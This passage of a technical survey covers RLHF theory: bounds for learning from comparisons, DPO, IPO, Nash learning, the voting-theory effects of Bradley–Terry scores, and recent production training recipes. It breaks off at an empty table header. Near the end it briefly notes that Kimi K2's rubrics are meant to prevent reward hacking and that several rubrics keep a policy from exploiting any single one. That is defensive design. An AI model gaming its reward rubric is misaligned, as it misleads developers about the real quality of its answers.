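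Zhu and colleagues' main theorem is that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the policy uses pessimistic estimates, which deduct a margin of error from each score, and if the comparisons cover the kinds of answers that the optimal policy gives. They also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They offer the result as a reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near text that the reward model has seen. Ziegler and colleagues had already given that reason in 2019, without a theorem.

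The same paper shows that OpenAI could safely split InstructGPT's rankings into pairs if the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. Each pair taken alone then follows the Bradley–Terry model, so ignoring the dependence between pairs makes the estimate less precise but does not pull it toward the wrong value. Zhu and colleagues proved that the estimates converge whether the rankings are split or fitted whole, and that fitting them whole is more precise in large samples. Their variance formulas imply that the difference in precision is modest. When all the answers are equally good, splitting requires about 6% more rankings of four answers, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same precision.

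### Turning comparisons into rewards

Much of this work developed special algorithms for comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, instead built an interface that lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm run on comparisons:

1. Run a random policy once and keep the resulting trajectory as a fixed yardstick.
2. When the learning algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, check whether all the reward functions that are still plausible nearly agree on how far it is above or below the yardstick.
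3. If they agree, return that value without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, have people compare the trajectory with the yardstick m times, convert the win rate into a score gap, and discard the reward functions that no longer fit.

If the learning algorithm can tolerate small errors in the rewards, it needs exactly as much experience as it would with real rewards. The number of human judgments depends on the complexity of the class of reward functions, but not on how long the algorithm trains. This complexity is measured by the eluder dimension, roughly the largest number of mistakes a learner might have to make before it identifies the right function. The proof uses this dimension to bound how often step 4 can occur.

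Each occurrence requires a number of repeated judgments, m, proportional to 1/(ε²α²), where ε is the required accuracy of the rewards and α is the smallest slope of the curve that links score gaps to win rates. For an accuracy of 0.1 and score gaps of up to 2, this factor alone is about 9,000. RLHF developers usually collect a single judgment per pair.

The interface also requires knowing the shape of that curve. Wang and colleagues proved that the best policy can be impossible to determine without this knowledge, and also when judges never make mistakes. Suppose people always prefer A to B and B to C, and the agent must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The right choice depends on whether B is closer in value to A or to C, but perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order. If judges are sometimes inconsistent, how often they prefer one option to another indicates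 how far apart the two are in value, which is the principle Thurstone used in 1927.

### A known class, its dimension and coverage

These theorems assume that the true reward belongs to a class of functions given to the learner in advance. If people's preferences form a cycle, no reward function fits them. Wang and colleagues handle such cases by looking for a von Neumann winner. Production reward models are also not weighted sums of fixed features, because developers train all or most of the network.

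Even if the assumption holds, the bound is large when the class has many dimensions. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 4,000 features in its last layer. With that many features, and leaving out the constant and the coverage term, Zhu and colleagues' bound falls to one point after about 360,000 comparisons if score gaps are at most 2, and after about 2 trillion if they can reach 10. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on 33,000 rankings, and it was still useful, so the bound is far too loose for planning how many comparisons to collect.

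Coverage is hard to check in advance because it depends on what the trained policy will write. If one type of answer makes up one in 10,000 of the compared answers but half of the trained policy's output, it is 5,000 times as common in the output as in the data. The reward model's errors on those answers then matter far more than its average accuracy suggests.

### Large score gaps

The difference between 360,000 and 2 trillion comes from the slope of the logistic curve, which equals the information that one comparison gives about the score gap. The inverse slope is 4 when the scores are equal, about 9.5 at a gap of 2 and about 22,000 at a gap of 10. Gaps near 10 are realistic, since the gap is 9.2 if people choose a correct answer over a wrong one 99.99% of the time.

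*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scaling is a real problem and not just a weakness of the proofs. Two answers with scores of 10 and 8 would beat an answer with a score of 0 in 99.995% and 99.966% of comparisons, so people would have to judge thousands of pairs before any difference appeared. Against an answer with a score of 8, they would win 88% and 50% of the time. An algorithm that compares its new answers with those of a weak reference model therefore soon stops learning.

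The algorithm, SE-POPO, trains in stages. In each stage, a fixed policy supplies the second answer of every pair, and the algorithm favors policies that might beat it more often. The resulting policy becomes the opponent for the next stage. While the opponent is weak, each stage improves on its reward by at least a constant amount, so about R stages are enough for rewards that span a range of R. Once the opponent is close to the best policy, a difference in win rate translates into a difference in reward without the exponential factor. The theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features. Under this assumption, the algorithm needs Õ(dR⁷ ln(N/δ)/ε²) comparisons in total, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and ε is the permitted loss.

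At R = 10, R^7 is 10 million, while e^R is about 22,000, and the exponential overtakes R^7 only when R exceeds about 21. Whether the new guarantee is better at realistic values of R therefore depends on the exponents and constants in the older guarantees.

*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), also bounds the regret during training. The algorithm picks the option with the highest estimated reward, then an opponent with both a high estimate and high disagreement among the plausible reward functions. When both options are nearly the best available, the gap between their rewards is small and the slope of the logistic function is near its maximum of ¼, which makes the comparison informative. The proof shows that the number of other rounds grows only logarithmically. This argument requires the regret of both options to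 be small, even if the developer cares only about the first, because the result of a comparison with a poor opponent is too predictable to be informative.

For linear rewards between −B and B, the regret is

Õ(d√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)²),

where σ′(2B) is the slope at the largest possible gap. The exponential factor has disappeared from the term that grows with √T, but it remains in the second one, squared. With one feature and gaps of up to 2, the first term becomes the larger after about 8,000 comparisons, if we ignore constants and logarithms. With gaps of up to 10, that takes about 3 × 10¹⁹. The improvement is therefore real in the limit but irrelevant to any dataset that people could label.

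SE-POPO, by Chen and colleagues, measures regret as lost win rate instead of lost reward in only one stage, though Zhang and colleagues say this redefinition is how the work escapes the exponential dependence. Its main theorem limits the reward lost by the final policy, but not the losses along the way. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adopts the win-rate measure outright. Other new results keep the exponential dependence. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) guarantees that the better of the two answers a user sees stays, in total, nearly as good as a trusted baseline, but its regret bounds still contain the inverse slope.

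### Regret under a KL penalty

The bounds above measure reward without the KL penalty. In 2024 Wei Xiong and colleagues included the penalty in their theoretical analysis and studied training in rounds, with new comparisons in each. Chen and colleagues write that the exploration rule in this analysis requires solving an optimization problem that is intractable for a language model, and that experiments in such work often use simplified versions. In those cases the guarantees do not apply to the models trained in the experiments.

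*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that the learner does not need an exploration rule. In each round, the learner fits the reward model, computes the policy that is optimal for that model under the penalty, samples two answers from that policy and collects a judgment. It gets no bonus for trying uncertain answers, yet its regret against the best penalized policy grows only with ln T, much more slowly than the √T of the earlier bounds.

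Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from this result. They first consider a learner that observes noisy rewards between 0 and 1, then extend the theorem to comparisons. With a penalty multiplier β, the regret for observed rewards is

O((1/β) e^(2/β) ln T ln(NT/δ)).

The learner needs no exploration beyond what the penalty provides. Under the formula for the optimal penalized policy, every answer's probability stays within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the reference policy. Any two policies the learner uses therefore give each answer probabilities within a factor of e^(2/β) of each other, so the data from earlier rounds always cover the answers the current policy generates. The squared error of the reward estimate falls in proportion to 1/t after t rounds. Each round's regret is proportional to this squared error, so total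 regret over T rounds grows in proportion to ln T.

This works only if the penalty is strong. The factor (1/β)e^(2/β) is 7.4 when β is 1 and about 109 when β is 0.5. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02 it is about 10⁴⁵, and InstructGPT's rewards were not confined to a range of 1. In the paper's analysis, adding an exploration bonus gives a better bound when the penalty is weak.

The exponential growth may result from the method of proof rather than from the problem itself. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) reports simulations with 10,000 rounds in which total regret first rose in proportion to 1/β and then leveled off. Over time, regret grew as ln T under a strong penalty and as √T under a weak one. These simulations used a different preference model with few dimensions, so they show only that exponential growth is not inevitable.

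Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even a ln T regret bound makes greedy training look slower than it is, because a penalized policy keeps refining the probabilities of all its answers long after the reward model ranks the best one first. Kang therefore counts only the reward lost by picking the answer that the reward model ranks first. Measured this way, the total regret never exceeds a fixed limit. When the comparisons are collected beforehand from the reference policy, the expected loss shrinks exponentially with their number.

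The theorem requires the best answer to beat every other by some minimum margin, for every reward function in the class. This is plausible for a short list of distinct answers, but among all possible texts the best answer usually has a rewording that is almost as good, so the margin is tiny. Kang interprets the condition as requiring a gap that users would notice between the answers the model is likely to produce.

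### Fresh comparisons and chosen queries

In 2024 Yuda Song and colleagues used coverage to explain why training with fresh samples often beats training on a fixed dataset. They compared standard RLHF with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly to a set of recorded comparisons, and proved that methods like DPO need data covering every policy that training might reach. A method that samples from the policy it is training can measure the KL penalty on that policy's outputs. This keeps the policy near the reference policy, so the data need to cover only policies near the reference. The result fits the experiments of Christiano and colleagues and of Anthropic, in which comparisons collected during training worked better than early ones alone.

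In 2024, Kaixuan Ji, Jiafan He and Quanquan Gu proposed a rule for choosing which pairs people should judge, and proved bounds on its regret and number of queries. In the practical version, people label a pair only if the current model scores the two answers similarly. Otherwise, the algorithm trains on the preference the model predicts. In experiments on language models, this version matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels.

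That saving matters most when experts do the labeling. But under the rule, no person gets the chance to correct the model when it is confidently wrong, and a test on average performance can miss this weakness. Query selection also does not always help. Choosing pairs by disagreement, much as Wang and colleagues' interface does, did worse than random choice on some of the 2017 tasks.

### Explaining practice or improving it

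Much of this theory justifies what developers were already doing. Zhu and colleagues present their results as validating InstructGPT's success, and Kang tries to explain why simple methods work so well. Developers used fresh comparisons in 2017 and the KL penalty in 2019, and their language models explored only through random sampling. Theorists spent years designing exploration bonuses, which are hard to implement, before proving that random sampling can be enough.

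SE-POPO is a documented case of theory influencing practice, because Chen and colleagues derived its changing opponent and its bonus from an analysis of the exponential factor. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which another language model judges the answers, SE-POPO scored 40.1%, compared with 36.1% for DPO repeated in rounds and 38.2% for an earlier exploration method. On new prompts like those used in training, which Chen and colleagues consider the more relevant test, the differences were much smaller, with 73.3% for SE-POPO, 72.4% for repeated DPO and 73.0% for the earlier exploration method.

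Chen and colleagues dropped the part of the original bonus that required generating new answers at every training step, because it was too slow. They later proved that the shortened bonus has nearly the same guarantee.

They also tested their diagnosis separately, using repeated DPO without any bonus. The third round raised the win rate against the initial model from 87.0% to 91.2% when both answers in each pair came from the latest policy, but only from 86.8% to 89.4% when one came from the initial model. A developer can sample both answers from the latest policy without adopting the rest of the algorithm. Anthropic was already comparing replies from its newest policies in 2022.

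## Methods without a reward model: direct preference optimization and Nash learning

In 2023, researchers proposed two ways to train a policy on comparisons without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Stanford University, keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but takes the scores from the policy's probabilities. Nash learning from human feedback, from Google DeepMind, uses no scores and trains the policy to win comparisons.

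### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to avoid reinforcement learning, which they considered complex and often unstable. They started from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty,

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where ρ is the reference policy and β is the penalty multiplier. Nobody can compute the normalizing sum Z(x) for a language model, because it covers every possible answer. But solving the formula for the reward gives

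r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of the chosen answer w and the rejected answer l. Both belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the term β ln Z(x), and it cancels:

P(w beats l) = σ(β ln[π*(w|x)/ρ(w|x)] − β ln[π*(l|x)/ρ(l|x)]).

This formula links people's choices to the optimal policy without mentioning a reward. DPO replaces π* with the policy in training, π, and finds it by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the average of

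−ln σ(β ln[π(w|x)/ρ(w|x)] − β ln[π(l|x)/ρ(l|x)]).

This is the usual reward model loss with β ln(π/ρ) as the score. Computing it requires only the probabilities that the two models assign to the recorded answers, so the policy doesn't have to generate text during training.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The difference between the logarithms of these two changes is ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.39. Multiplying by β gives 0.139, which the logistic function converts to a 53.5% predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred. The loss is −ln 0.535 = 0.626, down from 0.693 at the start. For the policy to predict this choice with 73% confidence, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow from its starting value by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

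Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step size is proportional to the probability, under the policy's implied scores, that the rejected answer would be preferred, which is 46.5% in the example. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO can express every pattern of preferences that a reward model can. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry preferences, and exactly one of the reward functions that differ only by such constants has the form β ln(π/ρ).

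However, the loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it would also be 0.626 if the chosen answer's probability halved and the rejected answer's fell to an eighth of its original value. The lost probability would go to answers that nobody had compared.

Unlike the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper, the direct preference optimization paper by Rafailov and colleagues cites research on dueling bandits, including work on the von Neumann winner. It sets this research aside because a bandit learner receives labels as it runs, but developers of language models typically have a fixed set of comparisons.

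### First results

In one test, models had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier defined the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

Another test used the comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summary project. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

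In the third test, on Anthropic's dialogue data, the public PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tried did no better than the base model. They instead compared DPO with picking the best of 128 answers, and DPO roughly matched it. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters. The tests showed that DPO was an effective and computationally light alternative to PPO at that size, but a better-tuned PPO could have narrowed or reversed DPO's lead.

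### Near-certain preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that the KL penalty has little effect when preferences are nearly certain. If A always beats B, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite score gap. The optimal policy then never generates B, however large β is and however often the reference policy generates it.

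In small samples, one answer often wins every comparison. If A beats B 80% of the time, A has a 51% chance of winning three comparisons out of three. With a single comparison, the usual case in RLHF, one answer always has a perfect record. DPO can then keep reducing its loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability toward zero. Standard RLHF is less prone to this, according to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, because developers regularize the reward model, which makes it underfit and keeps its scores finite. DPO has no reward model, so it loses this accidental protection, though stopping training early can help.

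Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the policy's average win rate instead of a Bradley–Terry score:

average chance of beating an answer drawn from μ − τ KL(π‖ρ),

where μ is the source of the compared answers and τ is the penalty multiplier. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so IPO's optimal policy never changes the ratio between two answers by more than a factor of e^(1/τ).

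IPO also trains directly on recorded comparisons. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the ratio between the chosen and the rejected answer, which is ln 4 in the example above. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives it, the loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))².

With τ = 0.1, the target for h is 5, a factor of about 148. The loss rises again past the target, so training doesn't push the rejected answer's probability to zero even if the preferred answer wins every comparison. If A wins 80% of its comparisons with B, the average loss is lowest at h = 3, a factor of 20. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small bandit problems, so their paper proves the point about certainty but doesn't show that IPO trains better language models.

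*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes several other variants that change more. Kahneman–Tversky optimization replaces comparisons with separate labels of "good" or "bad", and treats losses and gains differently. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token as the score, so that long answers have no built-in advantage or disadvantage. Odds ratio preference optimization trains the model to imitate the chosen answers and learn from comparisons in a single stage. The last two methods have no KL penalty.

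### When DPO matches RLHF

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the networks are flexible enough and the comparisons are unlimited, DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when the networks are too limited. They rated each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty, still assuming unlimited comparisons:

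| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the optimal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy network cannot | RLHF at least as good | Depends on the case |

InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model was much smaller than its largest policy, and a mismatch like that could favor DPO. RLHF has the advantage when the policy is the weaker network, because it can learn the true reward first and then find the best policy the network can represent. DPO fits the policy to the comparisons, and the policy that fits them best may not have the highest reward. Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't remove DPO's disadvantage here.

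RLHF can also do better than DPO when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features can reduce the error to about k ln d/n. If 10 of 4,000 features matter, DPO needs roughly 50 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants. But fitting that reward model requires searching through sets of features, which is usually impractical. A more practical method has an error of about √(k ln d/n), which in this example is lower than DPO's only up to about 190,000 comparisons. Ordinary reward models are not fitted to find sparse solutions, so the result shows only that a separate reward model can reduce the number of comparisons needed.

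Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a stricter condition, under which the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives every chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. That can fail when the reference policy strongly favors the rejected answer. Suppose the reference policy produces the rejected answer 20 times as often as the chosen one, the chosen answer's reward is one point higher, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy divides that ratio by e^2, or about 7.4, so it still produces the rejected answer about 2.7 times as often.

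The example shows a real problem, which RLHF shares. The derivation of DPO does not require the optimal policy to favor the chosen answer, and with unlimited comparisons DPO's target would be the same ratio of 2.7 to 1. IPO has a similar limit. With a target factor of 148, it can reach zero loss and still give a higher probability to a rejected answer that the reference policy wrote 1,000 times as often as the chosen one.

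Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO's training signal fades before the policy has reversed such a preference, but this effect is weak at common settings. The weight on a comparison starts at one half, whatever the reference policy prefers. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.43 after the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one has grown twentyfold. They propose adding a constraint that the policy should give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which deliberately changes the goal of RLHF.

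The methods can differ much more when the data omit some answers. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example in which the comparisons cover only answers A and B. IPO's loss fixes the ratio between their probabilities but does not constrain C, so a policy that almost always writes C can have the lowest possible loss, even if the reference policy never writes C. DPO has the same weakness, but the KL term in RLHF would penalize such a policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk without a reward model by training several policies on separate parts of the data and favoring answers on which the policies agree. Its guarantee requires the data to cover one good policy rather than every possible policy, but the proof applies only to policies that store a separate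 probability for each answer.

### Five annotators, three answers

DPO and RLHF both combine everyone's choices into one score per answer. Suppose three of five annotators rank A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A third. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it is the Condorcet winner. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A and 20% for C.

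Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, with A's score fixed at 0, gives B a score of 0.31 and C a score of −1.24. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. If the reference policy produces each answer a third of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces B 95% of the time, even though three of the five annotators prefer A to B.

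This follows from Zermelo's result that fitted scores rank the options by their number of wins when every pair is compared equally often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to RLHF, gives a more general version for unlimited comparisons when each answer's score can vary freely. The scores then rank the answers by their average win rate against the sampled answers, which is the Borda order. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for RLHF and drew attention to its consequence when annotators want different things.

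B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five rank A last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda rule favors broadly acceptable answers, and its critics object that this can favor bland answers over distinctive ones. Either way, the developer has adopted a voting rule, usually without deliberately choosing it.

The result also depends on which answers are in the data. B's lead comes entirely from beating C. B has the highest score if C makes up more than 20% of the sampled answers, and A does if C makes up less. Adding three paraphrases of A and sampling all six texts equally would reduce C's share to one sixth and put A first, even though no one's preferences had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but it requires someone to define how similar two texts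 must be to count as near-duplicates.

Developers also change the winner if they discard minority votes, a step that looks like noise removal. If they ask all five annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's verdict, A wins both its comparisons and B wins one. A model trained on these verdicts ranks A first, so it follows the Copeland rule instead of the Borda rule.

Reward models have a further problem in practice, because the scores of different answers share parameters. Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward model can put two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better. The training loss is a sum over all comparisons, and the parameters that best fit the other comparisons may reverse that pair. This could not happen if each answer had a separate score.

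Pairwise choices also don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Each wins 50% of the time, so a single comparison per person cannot distinguish broad approval from a sharp split. Under some assumptions, it is enough to ask each person for two comparisons or for the best of three answers. OpenAI's 2019 project used a similar method, asking people to pick the best of four.

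### Is the right order enough?

A defender of single scores can reply that a score need only put answers in a good order. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, provide some support for this. Let the excess loss be the average logistic loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. They show, from standard results on classification, that the share of human choices a model predicts correctly falls short of the best possible share by at most

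√(2 × excess loss).

A Bradley–Terry model with inaccurate probabilities can therefore still order most pairs correctly. In the example with five annotators, the model's order (B, A, C) agrees with 67% of individual choices, while the best possible order (A, B, C) agrees with 73%. The loss is 7 percentage points, far below the formula's upper bound of 47.

Wills and colleagues also measure how far preferences are from fitting any set of scores. For three answers, they add up the log-odds that the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this sum is always zero. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 75%, the sum is 1.39 + 0.85 − 1.10 = 1.14. These preferences rank A over B over C consistently, but no scores reproduce the win rates. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, the sum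 is 4.2. When the average squared sum is above zero, some excess loss remains however large the network is. Under additional assumptions, they prove a lower bound on this loss that is proportional to that average.

The reply is reasonable for most pairs, but training a policy concentrates on the top of the ranking. In the five-annotator example, the model gets only the pair A and B wrong, yet this mistake determines what the policy writes 95% of the time. The score gap also matters, because the optimal policy depends on the gap divided by β. If preferences form a cycle, no ranking is right for every pair.

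### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads two answers together and estimates the chance that a person prefers one of them. Because it doesn't score each answer separately, it can represent circular preferences. The policy to look for is then

π* = the policy π with the highest worst-case chance of beating another policy π′.

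This is the von Neumann winner from research on dueling bandits, with policies as the options. It is also a Nash equilibrium of the game between two policies, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Halpern and colleagues note that voting theorists call the same idea the maximal lottery, and that several fields rediscovered it independently. Kaufmann and colleagues credit Wang, Liu and Jin with first treating learning from human feedback as such a game.

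*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), which presents a later method for the same problem, uses an extreme case in which the first of three options always beats the second, the second always beats the third, and the third always beats the first. The equilibrium there picks each option a third of the time. In the five-annotator example, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is always to write A. Nash learning follows the majority in that case but does nothing for the two annotators who rank A last.

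Munos and colleagues argue that Nash learning reflects a divided population better than reward maximization does. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have different preferences among three answers. A tiny change in the groups' sizes makes a reward maximizer switch from always writing one answer to always writing another, while the Nash policy still gives each answer a probability close to one third. This contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. With the penalty, a reward maximizer also gives nearly equal probabilities to answers with nearly equal scores, provided the reference policy gives those answers equal probability.

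### The Nash-MD algorithm

For training, Munos and colleagues subtract a KL penalty with multiplier τ from each player's win rate, which guarantees a single equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps in each round t, starting from t = 0, with a step size η = 2/(τ(t + 2)):

1. Build an opponent q by mixing the current policy π with the reference policy ρ, so that q(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1 − ητ) ρ(y)^(ητ).
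2. Calculate each answer's chance of beating an answer drawn from q.
3. Make the new probability of each answer y proportional to q(y) e^(η × y's chance of beating q).

With the five annotators, an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, the first opponent is the reference policy itself. C makes up a third of its answers, so B does best, and the new policy writes A 33% of the time and B 65%. The next opponent writes C less often, which helps A. A's share rises to 47% in the second round and 55% in the third, and eventually approaches 64%. For comparison, these are the optimal policies of the three approaches, in percent:

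| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 33 | 65 | 2 |
| Nash learning, τ = 0.1 | 64 | 31 | 5 |

The order of the shares is comparable across all rows, but their size isn't comparable between the first row and the others, because β applies to scores and τ to win rates. IPO puts B first even though it doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, because it maximizes the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how IPO's optimal policy depends on the source of the compared answers. Nash learning avoids this dependence in principle by letting the opponent change along with the policy.

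After T rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, about 8,000 rounds guarantee a divergence below 0.1. Unlike most bounds for dueling bandits, this bound does not grow with the number of options. But it assumes that the preference model is correct, and each round requires the exact win rate of every possible answer, which nobody can calculate for a language model.

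The practical version of Nash learning instead samples one answer from the policy and another from a mixture of the policy and the reference policy. The reward is the preference model's estimated probability that the first answer wins, minus one half and a KL penalty. An ordinary policy gradient algorithm then trains the policy on this reward. So Nash learning, unlike DPO, still needs reinforcement learning and a separate preference model.

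Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge. The best variant, which trained against an opponent that was one eighth reference policy, beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Two variants with slightly more of the reference policy won 51.9% and 56.1% of the time, and one that trained only against the reference policy won 14.8%. The 59.8% is the highest of a dozen variants' results, and the uneven results for similar settings suggest that it is partly noise. They say the comparison was not meant to show that either method is better, because the results also depend on the quality of the preference model and the reward model, and they did little tuning.

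### Self-play and later results

A simpler option, self-play preference optimization, trains one policy against itself. Both players face the same game, so one policy can take both sides, whereas the earlier "sparring" method for dueling bandits trained two learners. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is the share of the others that it beats. Gokul Swamy and colleagues developed the method in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

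*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) places self-play at one end of a range and training against a fixed source of answers at the other. Munos and colleagues add that IPO approximates the Nash equilibrium if the comparisons always come from the current policy. Whether the developer keeps collecting comparisons can therefore matter more than which loss they choose.

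When preferences are circular, self-play may keep cycling around the equilibrium without converging. A policy that learns to play rock will next learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. For many such algorithms, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing many large language models takes a lot of space. Nash-MD avoids this problem by mixing the reference policy into the opponent. In Munos and colleagues' test, it also beat self-play 59.2% of the time, though that figure comes from the same selected variant. Raheja and Pochhi mention a newer algorithm, EGPO, whose latest policy also converges to the equilibrium.

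The strongest theoretical case for Nash learning concerns people's average satisfaction. Suppose each annotator privately values every answer between 0 and 1 and picks A over B with probability σ(η × the difference in value), where η now measures how decisively people choose. Gölz and colleagues, whose theorems Halpern and colleagues report, studied the ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method delivers in the worst case. For large η, this ratio can reach about η for a Bradley–Terry reward model without a KL penalty. Nash learning guarantees a ratio of about η/2, the lowest any method can guarantee with one comparison per person. Nash learning is therefore better by a factor of at least about two in the worst case, but such cases may be much rarer than disagreements that both methods handle well.

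Nash learning also doesn't fully solve the problem of duplicates. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the total probability that the answer and its copies receive at the equilibrium, as Dudík and colleagues argued for the von Neumann winner. But Halpern and colleagues point out that adding an almost identical answer can change the equilibrium, however small the difference. A slight but consistent preference for one wording is enough for one paraphrase to beat another, and a language model can produce any number of paraphrases.

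## Preference learning in production models, 2023–2026

InstructGPT's only reward came from a model trained on human comparisons. Developers have since found other sources of reward, and some have stopped training Bradley–Terry reward models.

### Published recipes

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, followed InstructGPT's method but repeated it many times. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, an online chapter of the RLHF textbook, counts 14 stages of data collection, and Lambert's textbook counts five rounds of RLHF. Meta's annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, and the reward model's loss used this as a margin m:

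−ln σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer − m).

If the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the other, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. Other developers have collected such grades without using them in training. Anthropic's annotators used an eight-point scale in 2022, but Anthropic trained its reward model only on which answer they chose.

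The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 (2024) first on about a million example answers, then on about a million comparisons between answers, and finally on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. The comparison stage used DPO, with a language model as the judge.

DeepSeek-R1 (2025) put more emphasis on problems with checkable answers. According to Lambert's textbook, DeepSeek started with more than 100,000 filtered examples of reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until scores stopped improving. It next trained the model to imitate about 800,000 selected answers, roughly three quarters of them on reasoning. DeepSeek added reward models for general preferences only in the last stage, alongside the checkable problems.

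According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, then acts as a critic and ranks them by comparing pairs against rubrics, or written lists of criteria. Some rubrics state the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and annotators write others for particular kinds of instruction. The critic first learns from public and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating it on problems with checkable answers, hoping this also improves its judgment of writing. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends AI judges to coding and search agents and uses several alternative rubrics to keep the policy from exploiting any single one.

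*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped reward models that output a single number. For tasks that a program cannot check, the policy grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to write and grade answers at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this method needs only a small set of human annotations.

| Model | Method for open-ended answers | Source of the judgments | Updates | Place in training |
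|---|---|---|---|---|
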